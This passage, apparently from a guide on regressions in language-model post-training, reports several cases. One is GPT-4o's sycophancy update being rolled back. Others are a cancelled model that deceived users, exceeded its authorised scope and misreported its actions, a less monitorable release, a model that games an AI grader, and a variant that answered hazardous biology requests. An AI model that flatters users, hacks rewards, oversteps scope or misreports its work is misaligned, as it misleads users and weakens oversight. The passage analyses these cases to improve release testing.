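| After DPO and RL | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The reasoning model was less safe than the ordinary assistant on both tests, but most of the gap was already there after SFT, before any RL. The two branches used different data, so reasoning may not be the only cause. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the finished Instruct model gave unsafe answers twice as often as its own SFT checkpoint. Comparing the finished model only with the base model would have shown a large improvement and missed this increase. The SFT checkpoint may also have refused more harmless requests, which neither test measures because both consist of harmful ones.

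## Regressions that reached users of ChatGPT

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a general assistant model in ChatGPT, and it finished the rollout on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

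The fault came from a "mainline" update, OpenAI's term for its regular improvements to ChatGPT's models, and not from reasoning training. For each of these updates, OpenAI does new post-training on a pretrained model, with SFT on a broad set of good answers followed by RL with several reward signals. The regression was therefore between two versions of a product, and not necessarily between two stages of one training run, so a stage table for the new version alone might have shown nothing unusual.

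### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI tests many small adjustments independently and then combines them into one model. The April update combined fresher data with changes meant to make better use of user feedback and ChatGPT's memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To see how this can happen, suppose the total reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted sum of several signals:

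$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y)$$

As an invented example, suppose an honest answer's total reward is 0.4 higher than a flattering one's, and each of three proposed changes reduces that lead by 0.15. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.25. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and RL starts to reinforce flattery. The real changes weren't all rewards, so they probably interacted in a more complicated way.

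Testing every combination is impractical, since ten adjustments can be combined in 1,024 ways. Leaving out one adjustment at a time takes only ten extra training runs and would show which ones matter most. OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment and gave no results from such runs, so it is uncertain how much user ratings contributed to the regression.

User ratings were the main suspected cause from the start. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, so a model can hack the reward by exploiting users' flawed judgment. For example, someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic yes and regret it a month later, but the reward won't include the regret.

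### Why the update passed its checks

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before launch.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
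| Expert testers | How the model behaves in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its standard for how models should behave, explicitly discourages it, and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the company hadn't yet made that work part of its release process. Qwen's in-house tests picked up changes that its public benchmarks missed, but only because someone had thought to write those tests.

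A developer could test for sycophancy by asking a model how long a train takes if it leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05, then asking again with the user wrongly insisting that it takes 3 hours 25 minutes. One measure of sycophancy is the share of correct answers that the model abandons under this pressure. Testing whether a model feeds someone's anger is harder, because there is no single correct answer to compare with.

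The A/B test could have been misleading even with far more users. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so the model was likely to do well. A larger sample would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the answers were honest.

Some of the expert testers were uneasy, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted two sets of encouraging numbers over this vague warning, and later said that was the wrong decision. The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight, since experienced testers will sometimes dislike a model that is fine. But their unease was a good reason to spend a few days before launch finding out what felt off, and perhaps writing a test for it.

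### Withdrawal and new release rules

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, late on Sunday night. This quickly reduced much of the harm without changing the model's parameters. The full rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI could roll back because it still had the earlier model, but a rollback removes an update's useful changes along with its harmful ones.

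A slower rollout would have limited the damage. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI expanded the release from the first users to all of them in about a day, then needed two more days of monitoring to be sure there was a problem. If it had stopped at 1% of users for those two days, about five million people would have had the faulty model. But a slower rollout only helps if the developer is watching for the right thing, and the A/B test had already given the update to some users without alerting OpenAI to the problem.

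After the rollback, OpenAI changed its rules for releases:

- Problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

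The first rule matters most, because it lets testers stop a launch without quantitative proof. The alpha phase may help less than it seems, because people who volunteer to try unfinished models are probably not typical of those who ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI said that this use had grown a great deal within a year and had not been a primary focus.

OpenAI had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it proactively. By contrast, it published a safety document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an incremental update that October, with sections on mental health, deceptive interactions with users and performance in cases that users had flagged.

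### Worse writing in GPT-5.2

On 26 January 2026, developers asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. He said that OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes neglects one thing while focusing on another. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes weeks of similar complaints from users.

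OpenAI's launch announcements had reflected the same priorities. OpenAI promoted GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that the GPT-5.2 announcement emphasised spreadsheets, presentations, tool use and code, and mentioned technical writing only briefly, as an improvement in one version of the model.

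Altman's answer is good evidence that OpenAI considered the complaint justified, but weak evidence that reasoning training damages writing, because he described neglect rather than one stage undoing another. If OpenAI did too little work on writing, the model may never have learned to write as well as GPT-4.5, and the natural remedy would be better writing data. If the model wrote well after SFT and worse after reasoning RL, OpenAI would need to add general prompts to the RL stage or a repair step after it. Altman's remarks don't establish which explanation is correct, but a stage table with a writing test would. The second is plausible because reasoning RL lowered R1's ArenaHard score.

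The two problems also call for different release decisions. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to become sycophantic, but it chose GPT-5.2's priorities deliberately, and Altman still said it had done so "for good reason". A developer may reasonably accept weaker prose to get better code. But users who rely on the model for writing need to know about the trade-off, and Search Engine Journal advises them to retest their prompts whenever the default model changes.

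An average can hide the loss in this kind of trade. Suppose a developer has nine tests of reasoning and code and one of writing. If the first nine scores rise by 3 points each and the writing score falls by 15, the average rises by 1.2 points. But about 57% of InstructGPT customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. If the developer gave the writing test 57% of the weight, the average would fall by about 7 points.

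A high overall ranking can hide a weak area. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven professional domains but called it bad at software engineering. This isn't a measured regression, because the ranking compares models from different companies.

Altman had hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5. When GPT-6.2 came out in November 2026, he praised its intelligence but acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with", a broader complaint than poor prose. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes this statement, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also considers it very good at producing what an AI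 grader would rate highly, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. This is one commentator's assessment, but if it is right, the problem is similar to GPT-4o's, where rewarding users' approval produced flattery. Rewarding an AI grader's approval may produce work that scores well but doesn't do what the user asked.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Users could still experience a regression, since a short answer to a hard problem may be unpleasant to read or address a slightly different question.

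### Regressions that OpenAI found or disclosed

In May 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, and they didn't directly block launches. A poor result on deception later helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, which OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and the other of reporting its actions.

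In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for making it. The GPT-4o launch gives this argument some support, because OpenAI set aside its own testers' doubts.

OpenAI sometimes releases a model despite a known regression. It disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehaviour is harder to detect by observing the model. OpenAI released Astra with added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have it use tools.

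Outside testers caught a much larger drop in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received early access on 26 October 2026. On one set of high-risk biology requests, earlier pre-release models had refused every time with OpenAI's external filters switched off, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1% of the time, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The model was released publicly on 17 November.

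Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused all of these requests throughout. Testing only the finished product would have shown a perfect score and no regression, because the filters hid the model's failures to refuse. DeepSeek-R1's external filter had a similar effect on HarmBench. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter, since attackers may get past the filters and developers may switch them off for trusted users. A developer therefore needs to test the model both with and without its filters.

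Capability tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The same variant scored about 61% on a virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but scored below it on two other biology tests. These scores exclude refused questions, so they measure how accurate the variant's answers were, not whether it should have given them.

The cause of the drop is unclear. The variants SecureBio tested shared one underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, so the low refusal rate may have come from how OpenAI configured the first variant rather than from a training stage erasing earlier behavior. A jump from 2.1% to 100% could also bring false refusals. SecureBio's separate BioTIER benchmark checks for this by testing whether a model answers harmless biology questions as well as whether it refuses hazardous ones.
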